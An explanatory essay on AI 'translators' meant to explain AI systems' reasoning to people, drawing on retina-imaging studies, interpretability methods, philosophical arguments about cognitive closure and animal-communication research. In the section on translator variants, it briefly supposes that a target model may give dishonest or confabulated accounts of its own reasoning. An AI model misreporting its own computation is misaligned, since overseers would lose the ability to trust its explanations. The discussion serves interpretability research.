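# AI translators for minds more complex than ours

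## The comprehension gap and the proposal of an AI translator

An AI translator is an AI system meant to explain its own thinking, or another AI system's, to people. Researchers have proposed such translators because AI systems now reach many correct answers in ways that people cannot follow. The comprehension gap is the difference between what a system thinks or knows and what a person can understand of it. The target model is the system whose thinking needs explaining, and the recipient is the person who has to understand the explanation.

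Photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, provide a well-documented example of the gap. Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a system on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts about them, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. It reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex, which means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would tell which was which about 97 times in 100. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, cite evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this. People could check the system's answers against the patients' records, but could not say what in the photographs the answers were based on.

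Poplin and colleagues produced heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of samples and the blood vessels in 71%. But *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a heat map gives only a location. Eye doctors look at the optic disc every day, so they learn very little from being told that the relevant information is there.

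### Opacity, size and foreign concepts

The system in the retina case is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on example inputs fit the known answers. The network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation.

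An activation can have thousands of entries, so researchers often picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space, called features, tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as stripes in a picture. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text.

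One source of the comprehension gap is opacity, meaning that the reasons for an answer exist only as numbers. In a 2019 interview, Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, the Google researcher Been Kim recalled a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, that neural networks are already perfectly interpretable because anyone can read every value in them. Kim replied that people do not think in pixel values and would instead say that there is a dog with puffy hair. If opacity were the only problem, a translator would solve it by finding out which numbers stand for what.

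Size is a separate obstacle. Even if every number had a clear label, a person would still face tens of millions of them in an image network like those in the retina studies. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses the term "Humphreys opacity", after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for cases where the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. This can happen even when each step is plain arithmetic. A translator can only deal with size by summarizing, which leaves things out.

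People use tools whose workings they cannot fully follow. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) gives the example of physicists who relied on Monte Carlo simulations, calculations that draw many random samples, even when some were inscrutable in practice. So size alone is a poor reason to distrust a system. The comparison is limited, though, because physicists had written down the theory behind their simulations, while nobody wrote down the concepts that a neural network acquires in training.

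The remaining source of the gap is concepts that the recipient lacks, which an explanation may still contain after it has been decoded and summarised. A superhuman concept is one that a system uses to outperform people and for which people do not yet have a word or idea. Chess may contain many. The computational biologist Matthew Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that the best chess programs often play in a way "too far past the human frontier" for people to understand fully. Grandmasters still study the programs' moves and improve by doing so.

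It is hard to tell a foreign concept from one that people simply never noticed, as the retina case illustrates. In a 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to tell men's eyes from women's, and used heat maps only to generate guesses about what might differ. They tested the guesses on 100 new photographs, then tested the ones that held up on another 400. Five differences remained, all of which can be described in ordinary words: in men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, had more branches, had more nodes (the points that branches connect) and covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

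They are also small, with the averages for men and women only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations apart. The group's own network was much weaker than the one from 2017, with an AUC that Delavari and colleagues later listed as 0.73. An earlier attempt by Yamashita's group combined measurements chosen from clinical knowledge and reached 77.9% accuracy, well short of the best networks. Nobody can yet tell whether whatever else the 2017 network detects is just as easy to describe or fits no human concept.

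### The proposal and its four variants

The proposal is to have an AI system do the decoding, summarising and rephrasing. This is attractive because language models write fluently at any level of difficulty, work faster than any human analyst, and can be trained to describe another model's activations in words, as in natural language autoencoders. Variants of the proposal differ in how capable the translator is relative to the target model. There can be a capability gap, or difference in ability, between the translator and the target model, and another between the translator and the recipient.

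The target model might explain itself, in which case no second system would have to become capable enough to understand it. The model may also have privileged access, meaning an advantage over other models in describing its own internal states. In a version of this idea called agentic interpretability, the model also tracks what the person understands and teaches accordingly. But a language model learned to talk about reasoning from text that people wrote, so it can give a plausible account of how a person would have solved the problem when its own computation worked differently.

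A separate model of about the same ability might do the explaining instead. This avoids relying on the target model's account of itself, which matters if there is any reason to doubt its honesty. But if the two models had similar training, they may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained differently.

A more capable translator should be better at interpreting the target model. But it is also further from the recipient in capability, so the people who most need to check its explanation are the least able to. This approach also does not work for the most capable model, because no more capable translator exists.

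A chain of models is meant to get around this. Each model explains the next stronger one, and people deal directly only with the weakest, so no single capability gap is large. But errors can accumulate along the chain. As an illustration, if each of ten links kept 95% of what mattered, and the losses were independent, about 60% would reach the person. A concept lost at one link is unlikely to be recovered at the next.

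### From "neuralese" to a translation layer

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) was an early paper to treat a network's internal signals as a foreign language. The experiments used pairs of AI agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two simulated cars that couldn't see each other had to cross the same intersection. A message might have contained the sending car's exact coordinates, or meant that it was entering the crossing, and nobody could tell which by looking at the numbers.

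No one speaks both neuralese and English, so there were no example translations to learn from. Andreas and colleagues therefore needed another test of a correct translation, and they took it from the study of meaning in natural language: two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the world. Let β(z, x) stand for the probabilities that a listener in situation x assigns to the speaker's possible situations on receiving message z. The error in translating z as z′ is then

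q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x) ‖ β(z′, x) ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over the situations in which the messages occur. The translator estimates q for each phrase in a stock collected from human players and picks the phrase with the lowest q.

Matching beliefs also partly protects performance. For a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, Andreas and colleagues proved that if q is at most D, a listener who acts rationally on a translated message earns an expected reward at most √(2D) lower than a listener who shares the speaker's language. This guarantee is useful only for good translations, because at D = 0.5 it already allows the loss of the entire reward.

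The difficulty comes when the listener's language has no close phrase. In a toy example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a separate name for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many". The speaker sees a hexagon, which in this game is large, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match it. The truest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but only "few" guarantees the listener will pull the right lever. A translator built solely to get good results would therefore describe a hexagon as a shape with few sides, and the listener would act correctly on a false belief. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to understand the system as well as work with it, so they prioritized true beliefs. The example shows why a translator shouldn't be judged only by how well people perform with its help.

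The method beat the alternatives by a modest margin. A simulated human listener read the translation of a car's message and had to identify which of two situations the car was in. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for randomly chosen translations and 77% when the messages came from people. The translator could only choose among phrases that people had already used, so it would have translated a concept foreign to humans as the nearest human one, without warning the reader.

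Two years later Kim described her own method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, as a "translator for humans". She gave Quanta Magazine the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a cancer-detecting network relies on fused glands, a sign that pathologists look for. The doctor first collects about 20 images that show fused glands. The method then represents the concept as a direction among the network's activations and scores, from zero to one, how much the concept raises the probability of a cancer prediction. A statistical test rejects the concept if a random direction has the same effect. The doctor can also test for faults this way, since a high score for "blue" would suggest that the network is responding to a colour artefact in the images.

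Kim wanted people to understand a system only well enough to use it safely, as one can use a chainsaw without knowing how the motor works. The method makes sense for that purpose, but the person has to supply the concept. In 2017 no ophthalmologist could have collected 20 examples of the decisive sign in the retina, because none knew of one. Kim mentioned a version in preparation that would discover concepts automatically. She still thought the exchange between person and machine was central, and said that medical experts usually arrive with their own list of concepts to test.

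Carter worries more about what AI systems produce than about what goes on inside them. His "legibility problem" is the risk that AI systems generate scientific knowledge in concepts that do not map onto human ones, which full access to a model's internals would not remove. He draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a field replaces its basic concepts with new ones that do not translate neatly into the old. Such changes used to take generations, and Carter thinks AI could compress them into years or months. He wants researchers to build systems for explaining findings as well as for making them, and expects a "translation layer" between human and AI science to become people's main point of contact with the frontier of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024) makes a related argument about AI tools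 in general, that science may enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

Carter also claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, but his own example of metformin is a difficult case for that claim. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over some 70 years, and researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Carter answers that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. That seems to support a weaker claim, that people need to understand how a discovery was tested more than why it works. A clinical trial could test an AI-designed drug just as well. Carter's concern about volume is more convincing. Laboratories and regulators cannot test every AI finding, and they need some idea of what the findings mean to choose sensibly among them.

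### What a translator has to do, and how far it might succeed

Whichever variant one prefers, a translator has to meet four requirements:

- It has to read the target model correctly. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the target model actually computes. A fluent claim that is false, or that has no basis in the target model, is a confabulation.
- It has to express what it finds in human terms. The retinal heat maps fell short here, since they gave a place and no description.
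- The recipient has to understand the result. An explanation that works for an eye surgeon may be useless to the patient.
- People less capable than the translator have to be able to check what it tells them.

The central objection to the proposal is that the explanations AI systems write may themselves become too complex for people to verify. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, raised it in a 2026 editorial in *Science*. According to Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can't keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026), the editorial also warned that AI is beginning to outpace people's understanding of it. If Horvitz and West are right, a translator leaves people with two systems they cannot follow instead of one. Another translator could explain the explanation, but the same doubt would apply to it. Demanding simpler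 explanations would not help much, because a simpler explanation omits more and the recipient cannot tell whether the omissions matter.

The objection is strongest when the only way to check an explanation is to retrace it. Some explanations have consequences that people can test by other means. Delavari and colleagues, for example, counted vessel branches in 400 photographs, which required no trust in the network or in the heat maps. Their test established a fact about eyes, but it did not show whether the network relies on the branches. Finding that out would take an experiment on the network, such as altering the vessels in a photograph to see whether the network's answer changes.

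How good a translator needs to be depends on what people want from it. At the lowest level of success, the recipient can predict what the system will do in a new case. At the next, the recipient can correct the system by finding a fault and knowing what to change. Kim's test for a colour artefact is a step towards this. Andreas and colleagues aimed at both levels, hoping that their approach would help people predict a model's behaviour and diagnose its errors. At the highest level, the recipient can use the system's concepts unaided.

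The retina work is a small example of people using new concepts for themselves. In the published version of the study, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the researchers taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the newly found differences. Before the training, the ophthalmologists performed at chance, no better than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. Learning to sort eyes is different from learning to predict when the network will make a mistake, so a person can reach the highest grade without first reaching the others. The approach has not yet worked as well for diseased eyes. When Delavari and colleagues trained networks on patients with diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina, the heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc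 and outer vessels in men. It remains unclear what the networks were responding to in those regions.

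## Arguments about whether some thoughts are closed to humans

The ophthalmologists in the retina study learned to see differences they had previously missed. An AI translator would work only if people could learn in this way across many subjects. If some thoughts are closed to every human, a translator could correctly identify one in the target model and still be unable to explain it to us, just as no choice of words would explain a mortgage to a cat. Philosophers argued about such limits long before there were AI systems. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding, and whether the person may use tools and take as long as they like.

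### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not equipped to solve. Even a question that people have long failed to answer could be either.

Chomsky argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) that biology gives us reason to expect mysteries. The genes that let a human grow arms, legs and a mammalian visual system also rule out wings and an insect's visual system, so he concludes that whatever gives an organism its abilities also limits them. If minds are part of the organism, the same should hold for thinking. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers because they lack the concept. Chomsky considers the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. He adds that a mystery is always a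 mystery for some particular kind of organism, and that a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries easy.

This is a good reason to expect limits somewhere, but it doesn't show where they are. It also leaves open whether tools could overcome a limit on the unaided mind. People have no wings but can fly in aircraft, and Chomsky himself grants that instruments sometimes let people navigate as well as ants and bees.

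In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if and only if its ways of forming concepts can never extend far enough to grasp the property or understand the theory. A property closed to some minds is still real. Electrons, for example, exist even though monkeys presumably cannot conceive of them.

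A mind can also notice a problem whose solution is closed to it. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it would find much of the physical world permanently baffling, and might wrongly conclude that the world itself was mysterious. A person studying a very capable AI system could be in a similar position if they knew exactly which of its successes needed explaining but could not understand the explanation.

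McGinn's own example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains why brains are conscious, and asks how people could form the concept of P. People can observe their conscious states through introspection, but not how those states depend on the brain. They perceive the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems to be the right kind of thing to explain an experience. He argues that inference from what people perceive does not help either, because they build theoretical concepts by extending observed ones, as when they think of a molecule as a much smaller version of an ordinary object. He concludes that P is closed to humans.

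In this argument, the obstacle is the way humans form concepts, not the complexity of the thought. Someone born blind lacks the concept of what it is like to see red, even though that experience is simple. More memory or a faster brain would therefore not help, and McGinn thinks that even a large increase in general intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts in the same way.

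He also distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Only relative closure is a particular problem for an AI translator, because if a problem is absolutely closed, no AI system has an answer to translate.

The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the assumption that he has listed every way to form a concept. He remarks that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and uses this to imagine an alien mind that could understand consciousness as people understand numbers. But people do mathematics too, and he gives little reason why their mathematical concepts could not take them further. Much of his argument is also about how people could arrive at P by themselves, whereas a translator would give them the finished theory. McGinn thinks that would be impossible, because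 people could not form the concepts needed to understand it. His best support is his argument that nobody could understand a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences without already grasping what those experiences are like. It is unclear how many of an AI system's concepts resemble experiences in this respect, though the concepts a chess program uses to choose moves probably don't.

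### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the idea of a limit to AI in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which makes two claims about advanced systems. The first, *unexplainability*, is that nobody can explain certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that neither claim applies to simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

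Yampolskiy's argument for unexplainability starts with a bank whose neural network uses 100 facts about each loan applicant. A report of all 100 facts and every parameter would just copy the network and enlighten no one. A report of only the two most important facts would be readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different. He argues that a useful explanation must be shorter than the model it explains and still keep all the relevant information, so explaining is a form of lossless compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without loss. He infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than the model. A system could make only decisions known to be explainable, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one.

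The counting is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, most of which are random. Training fits a network to highly structured data, so the count cannot show that any particular decision is incompressible. Yampolskiy also treats accurate explanations as if they had to be complete. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their annual income had been £3,000 higher. This explanation leaves out most of the calculation, but it can be exactly true, anybody can understand it, and the applicant could test it by applying again with a higher income. People who want a translator usually want this kind of answer, though they still need to know whether it leaves out something important.

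Yampolskiy bases his argument for incomprehensibility on the recipient's ability. Universities set entrance tests because some material demands a certain level of ability, and he predicts that any concept requiring an IQ above about 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. IQ is a poor measure for this purpose because it compares people with other people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale of intelligence exists, because there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh all the goals a system might pursue and all the environments it might face. If they are right, it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require an IQ of 250. Still, some people cannot follow what others can, and Yampolskiy needs only that observation to make a large capability gap worrying.

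Yampolskiy also argues from the theory of computation, which ranks abstract machines by what they can recognise. A machine with a small fixed memory cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances, while a machine with a suitable expandable memory can. He places people, in practice, in a weaker class than a superintelligent system, but concedes that the two would be in the same class given infinite time. His human recipient therefore mainly needs more time and memory. This limit is very different from McGinn's, because more time would not help McGinn's blind man.

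Yampolskiy's appeal to Kurt Gödel is less persuasive. Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But any decision an AI system has reached came from a finite calculation. A record of that calculation is a complete account of how the system reached the decision, even if nobody could read it all.

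### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that thoughts of the kind McGinn describes exist. His argument depends on universality, the point at which a system suddenly becomes able to do everything in some domain. The extracts in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on his book, use numerals as an example. Older systems needed new symbols for larger numbers and could only express numbers up to some limit. Ten digits, and a rule that a digit's value depends on its position, can express any whole number. Computers are universal in a similar way, since with enough time and memory one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal too.

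In a passage quoted in the online post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch presents a dilemma to anyone who believes some thoughts are closed to humans. If the supposed limit is one of speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no amount of automation could overcome it, the believer is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". An introduction to his interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler describes his view that the universe is comprehensible but nobody can ever understand it fully.

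McGinn insists that the true theory of consciousness is as natural as the theory of how the liver produces bile, so the charge of supernaturalism doesn't fit him. He locates the limit in human minds, and his view allows that a different mind could have the explanation. Chomsky has a separate reply, that something infinite can still have limits. There are infinitely many sentences of English, for example, but none of them is Greek. This reply works against a summary he quotes from the philosopher David Albert, according to which the capacities of a community that has mastered science are "literally, mathematically, infinite". It is less effective against the argument from universality, because a universal computer can run a program for Greek as easily as one for English.

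People who discuss AI on online forums often put the argument more bluntly. They reason that whatever a mind does is computable, and that a person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out any computation. So if no human could ever grasp a concept, no other agent could either. Critics point out that an ant's nervous system might count as a universal computer by the same reasoning. The usual answer is that nobody can teach an ant to use its nervous system that way, while people can learn to, and worked out the theory of computation themselves.

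That answer is reasonable, but it replaces the universal computer with a "universal learner", which lacks the computer's exact mathematical definition. Many people never learn calculus however hard they try. If learning ability varies by degrees among humans, defenders of the answer need to explain why the scale should stop at the cleverest human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a more general doubt by arguing that no finite being can achieve every goal in every environment.

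The forum argument establishes only that people could obtain the output of a computation. Its biggest gap is that they could do so without understanding what the computation is about. A clerk could follow written rules for translating Greek sentences into Hungarian without learning a word of either language. Deutsch's own standards are more demanding. He treats being able to program something as necessary for understanding it, which does not make it sufficient. He also denies that prediction is the purpose of science and cares instead about explanation.

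### Representing a theory without grasping it

The philosophers Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two senses of "understanding" in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). Representational understanding means having a connected set of ideas that accurately describes some part of the world. Psychological understanding means intuitively grasping a theory, whether or not it is true. Each can occur without the other. Medieval astronomers grasped Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth, even though it was false. Physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, although perhaps nobody can picture a particle that is in two places at once.

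Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confused finding a theory unintuitive with being unable to have it. He asks readers to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery of consciousness, and takes their bafflement as a sign that the true theory is out of reach. They reply that this shows, at most, that people would not find the theory intuitive if they had it. That seems right about McGinn's appeals to bafflement, but it doesn't answer his argument about how people form concepts, which concerns whether they could have the theory at all. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have not shown that the human mind is open to everything.

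Tools greatly extend what people can represent. Mathematicians can use infinity in equations without being able to imagine infinite space, and computers can work through equations that no person could solve by hand. An earlier paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), therefore distinguished what a mind can achieve with assistance from what it can achieve alone. Intuition is harder to extend, but it does change. Vlerick and Boudry mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intuition pumps", thought experiments designed to extend it. They also note that people once found it absurd that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill, or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

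Chomsky draws a gloomier conclusion from a similar story about Isaac Newton. Newton's contemporaries thought they understood something only if they could picture it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Gravity didn't fit that picture because it acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Physicists eventually stopped asking for a world they could conceive of and settled for theories they could understand. Chomsky thinks science lowered its goals, while Vlerick and Boudry would see the change as a normal way for science to advance. Both descriptions fit the facts, including the success of the physics.

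A translator might therefore give people an accurate theory that they never find intuitive. It would be more dangerous if it gave them a false theory that they grasped easily. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, so it would not alert people to the error. Training a translator to produce explanations that people find satisfying could make this failure more likely.

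### A chess win without an idea

Chess endgame tablebases are a good test of the claim that people can understand anything computable. A tablebase lists every position that can arise with a given small set of pieces, along with the result under perfect play and the number of moves it takes. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. It marks every position that is already checkmate, then those in which the player to move can deliver checkmate. Next it marks the positions in which every move lets the opponent win, and it repeats this process until it finds no new positions to mark. Any position left unmarked is a draw.

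The longest forced win with seven pieces on the board, counting the kings, is usually given as mate in 549 moves. It occurs in an ending of queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. Researchers have reported longer wins from partial searches of endings with eight pieces.

Anyone with the table could play out the 549-move win in about nine hours, at a move a minute. They could also check any single step by looking up all the opponent's replies and confirming that each one leaves them closer to mate. But they wouldn't learn from the table what the moves are for. After playing through an earlier, shorter win of this kind, the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner does.

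The example is a difficult case for Yampolskiy's account of explanation. He describes the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct, and imagines a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. By that standard, the tablebase explains all 549 moves. His example does not show the difference between proving a move correct and making sense of it, because a strong player could probably see the idea behind a 12-move sequence while checking it.

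People can represent what a seven-piece chess endgame table contains, at least in a thin sense, because the table is accurate and they can consult it, test it and act on it. But they don't grasp it intuitively, and they also lack part of what Vlerick and Boudry include in representational understanding, which requires ideas that fit together. The table is closer to an enormous list. A physicist who can't picture quantum superposition can still apply the equations to a new system, but a chess player who has only learned to look up moves in the table can't use that skill on a position with eight pieces.

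"Given enough time" would also mean a very long time here. Leaving out mirror images, those seven pieces can stand on the board in more than a trillion ways. A person working through the ending by hand, at one position a second, would need over 30,000 years. The forum argument allows for this because it sets no deadline, but nobody who must decide whether to trust an AI system can wait that long.

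The win may contain no idea at all, let alone one too deep for humans. The result might depend on a huge number of particular facts with no pattern that sums them up. A more intelligent player would then also have to search or look up the answer, and would have nothing to teach us. Vlerick and Boudry do not count limits of this sort as cognitive closure, because such limits would apply to any mind. One of their examples is a partly random process, which even a godlike intelligence could not predict with certainty. Yampolskiy likewise says that explaining remains difficult when the recipient is another AI system.

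In one sense the win has a short explanation, because the rules of chess and the procedure for building the table fit on a few pages and determine every entry. But getting from those pages to a particular move takes a vast calculation. Players want an explanation that is both short and quick to use, and general limits on the length of explanations don't show whether one exists for this ending.

Experiments could provide some evidence on that. If a neural network far too small to store the table learned to play the ending perfectly with hardly any search, it would have to be using some regularity, so there would be something for people to learn. If networks succeeded only when they were nearly as large as a compressed version of the table, that would be evidence, though not proof, that no such regularity exists. If none exists, a good translator would have to report that there is no reason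 for the move beyond the calculation, because any plan it described would be made up, however helpful it seemed.

### What each side would have to show

To show that a thought is closed to humans, someone would have to identify a concept that another mind has and show that people fail to acquire it even with good teaching, tools and time. An unsolved problem or a baffled expert is not enough. They would also need to explain the failure by how people form concepts, because otherwise better teaching might still work. It is possible to identify such a concept even if nobody can grasp it. If an AI system handles new cases well, with too little memory and search to succeed by brute force, it is reasonable to think that it has a concept of some kind. McGinn offers an explanation, but there is no agreed example of a mind that has the missing concept. Yampolskiy offers general reasons to expect failures,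 most of which concern length, time or ability.

People who think no thoughts are closed to humans would have to show that someone who can carry out a computation can also learn to use the idea behind it. The best evidence would be people learning a concept from a machine and then applying it to unfamiliar cases without the machine's help. The retina study provides encouraging evidence of this for a few differences that were easy to put into words, but it didn't test harder cases. Defenders of this view would also have to say how long the learning may take and whether it is enough for one gifted specialist to succeed. An explanation might not help a patient or a regulator if the only person able to follow it had spent 20 years preparing.

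## The comparison with animal minds

Writers on the comprehension gap often turn to animals because there is no agreed example of a thought that people cannot understand, while people understand plenty of things that cats do not. Some argue by analogy that a far more capable AI would be to us as we are to cats or ants. Others use AI to interpret the signals of real animals, such as whales, which tests machine translation between unlike minds. The analogy can only suggest what to expect from advanced AI. The work on animal signals produces data, but whales differ from AI systems in ways that affect what the data show.

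### People in the animals' place

Schwartz (2022), a Harvard physicist, argues in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* that scientists should stop expecting AI to explain its findings in human terms. His short comment in *Nature Reviews Physics* replies to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who had argued that a machine that understands something should be able to pass the knowledge on to a person. Their view resembles the saying, often credited to Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz answers that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same mental capacity on an evolutionary timescale, so we can learn little from the saying about explaining things across a wider gap. Nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and he sees no reason to expect machines to be able to explain things to us.

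Schwartz bases part of his case on size. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a cat's has about 10 trillion. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters. Schwartz estimated that such models were growing roughly tenfold a year and would pass the human brain by the end of the decade. He calls the estimate crude, and his own figures fit the conclusion badly. The number of connections is a poor guide to what a mind can learn or explain, since a cat has more than 18 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters, yet a version of PaLM called Minerva could answer many college-level science questions and write out its reasoning.

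Schwartz's example from particle physics is better. Physicists have to recognise short-lived particles, such as top quarks, from the debris they leave when they decay. They traditionally look for known signs in the debris. A neural network trained on simulated data does significantly better, and researchers can extract from it some quantities that people understand. But he points out that the network always outperforms those quantities, and he expects the gap to grow. The retina studies left a similar gap. Such a gap shows that the list of extracted quantities is incomplete, but what is missing might be hundreds of weak, ordinary clues that nobody has listed yet. The difficulty would then be the number of clues, whereas a cat fails at calculus because it cannot acquire even the basic concepts.

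Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, is more concerned with instructing a superior mind than with understanding one. He imagines humans who serve ants, doing what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and writes a series of fictional memoirs by them. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can only watch when an infection destroys the colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they set up vast anteater farms to supply more, which the ants could not understand even if someone tried to explain.

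One memoir closely resembles the proposal for an AI translator. The humans can study whatever they like, but they can help the ants only by telling them things. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants remain helpless against a fungus. In another memoir, the humans may act on theories that the ants don't understand, but only in ways that the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug. If people insisted on understanding everything an AI system did for them, they might also have to turn down its most useful help.

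Conitzer's argument assumes an AI that is to us as we are to ants, though he says many researchers may have a more modest system in mind. He also considers whether language and culture might let human understanding keep expanding. He finds this fairly plausible, but doubts anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond that understanding. As evidence for a limit, he points out that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But as Vlerick and Boudry argued, people can use a theory accurately without finding it intuitive, whereas an ant cannot use a theory of disease at all.

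The comparison also fails in other ways. People have language, so they can ask a question and say which part of the answer they didn't follow. Writing lets them keep a long argument outside their heads and divide it among specialists, and mathematics lets them reason about things that nobody can picture. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they start with human words and many human concepts, while humans and ants have no comparable connection. A system that learns mainly from its own experience, such as a chess program that trains by playing against itself, has less in common with people.

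People can also overestimate how foreign a machine is. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* discusses "rubbish images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that image networks confidently label as particular objects. Critics took these as a sign that the networks perceive the world in an alien way. Zhou and Firestone then asked people to choose from a list of labels, as the networks have to, and found that people could guess a network's choice with high accuracy. Much of the apparent strangeness came from an unfair comparison, since people can normally say that a pattern only resembles an object. The finding concerns perception and may not extend to a system's reasoning about mathematics or strategy.

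### Translation without a dictionary

The best-known attempt to translate an animal's signals is Project CETI (Cetacean Translation Initiative), a nonprofit that records sperm whales off Dominica and applies machine learning to the recordings. As with neuralese, there are no example translations to learn from. Unsupervised translation, which learns from separate collections of text in each language, has worked for pairs such as English and French, whose speakers write about much the same things. There is less overlap between whales and people, since whales don't communicate about things like smartphones.

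Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when such translation could succeed anyway. They define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both systems, would give. Let f be a translator that turns a whale message x into an English text f(x), and let f* be the mermaid's. The error of f is the probability that the two disagree on a message:

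err(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f*(x) ]

Since there is no mermaid, nobody can measure this error directly. The theory relies instead on a prior, ρ, which gives each English text a probability of being a plausible translation. A language model can supply one. GPT-3, for instance, rated a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence about its father. Given m recorded messages, the method then picks the candidate translator that makes all the translations together as plausible as possible, by maximising

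ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

A puzzle from Goldwasser and colleagues shows why translation might be possible without a dictionary, because the pattern of relations between words can rule out wrong translations. Someone who knows no Welsh has three Welsh sentences about which animal eats which, and four English ones. *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in the same sentence, and the only English sentence with a repeated animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* means "shark". *Eog* appears in a sentence with *siarc*, which makes it "salmon", and *bennog* must then be "herring".

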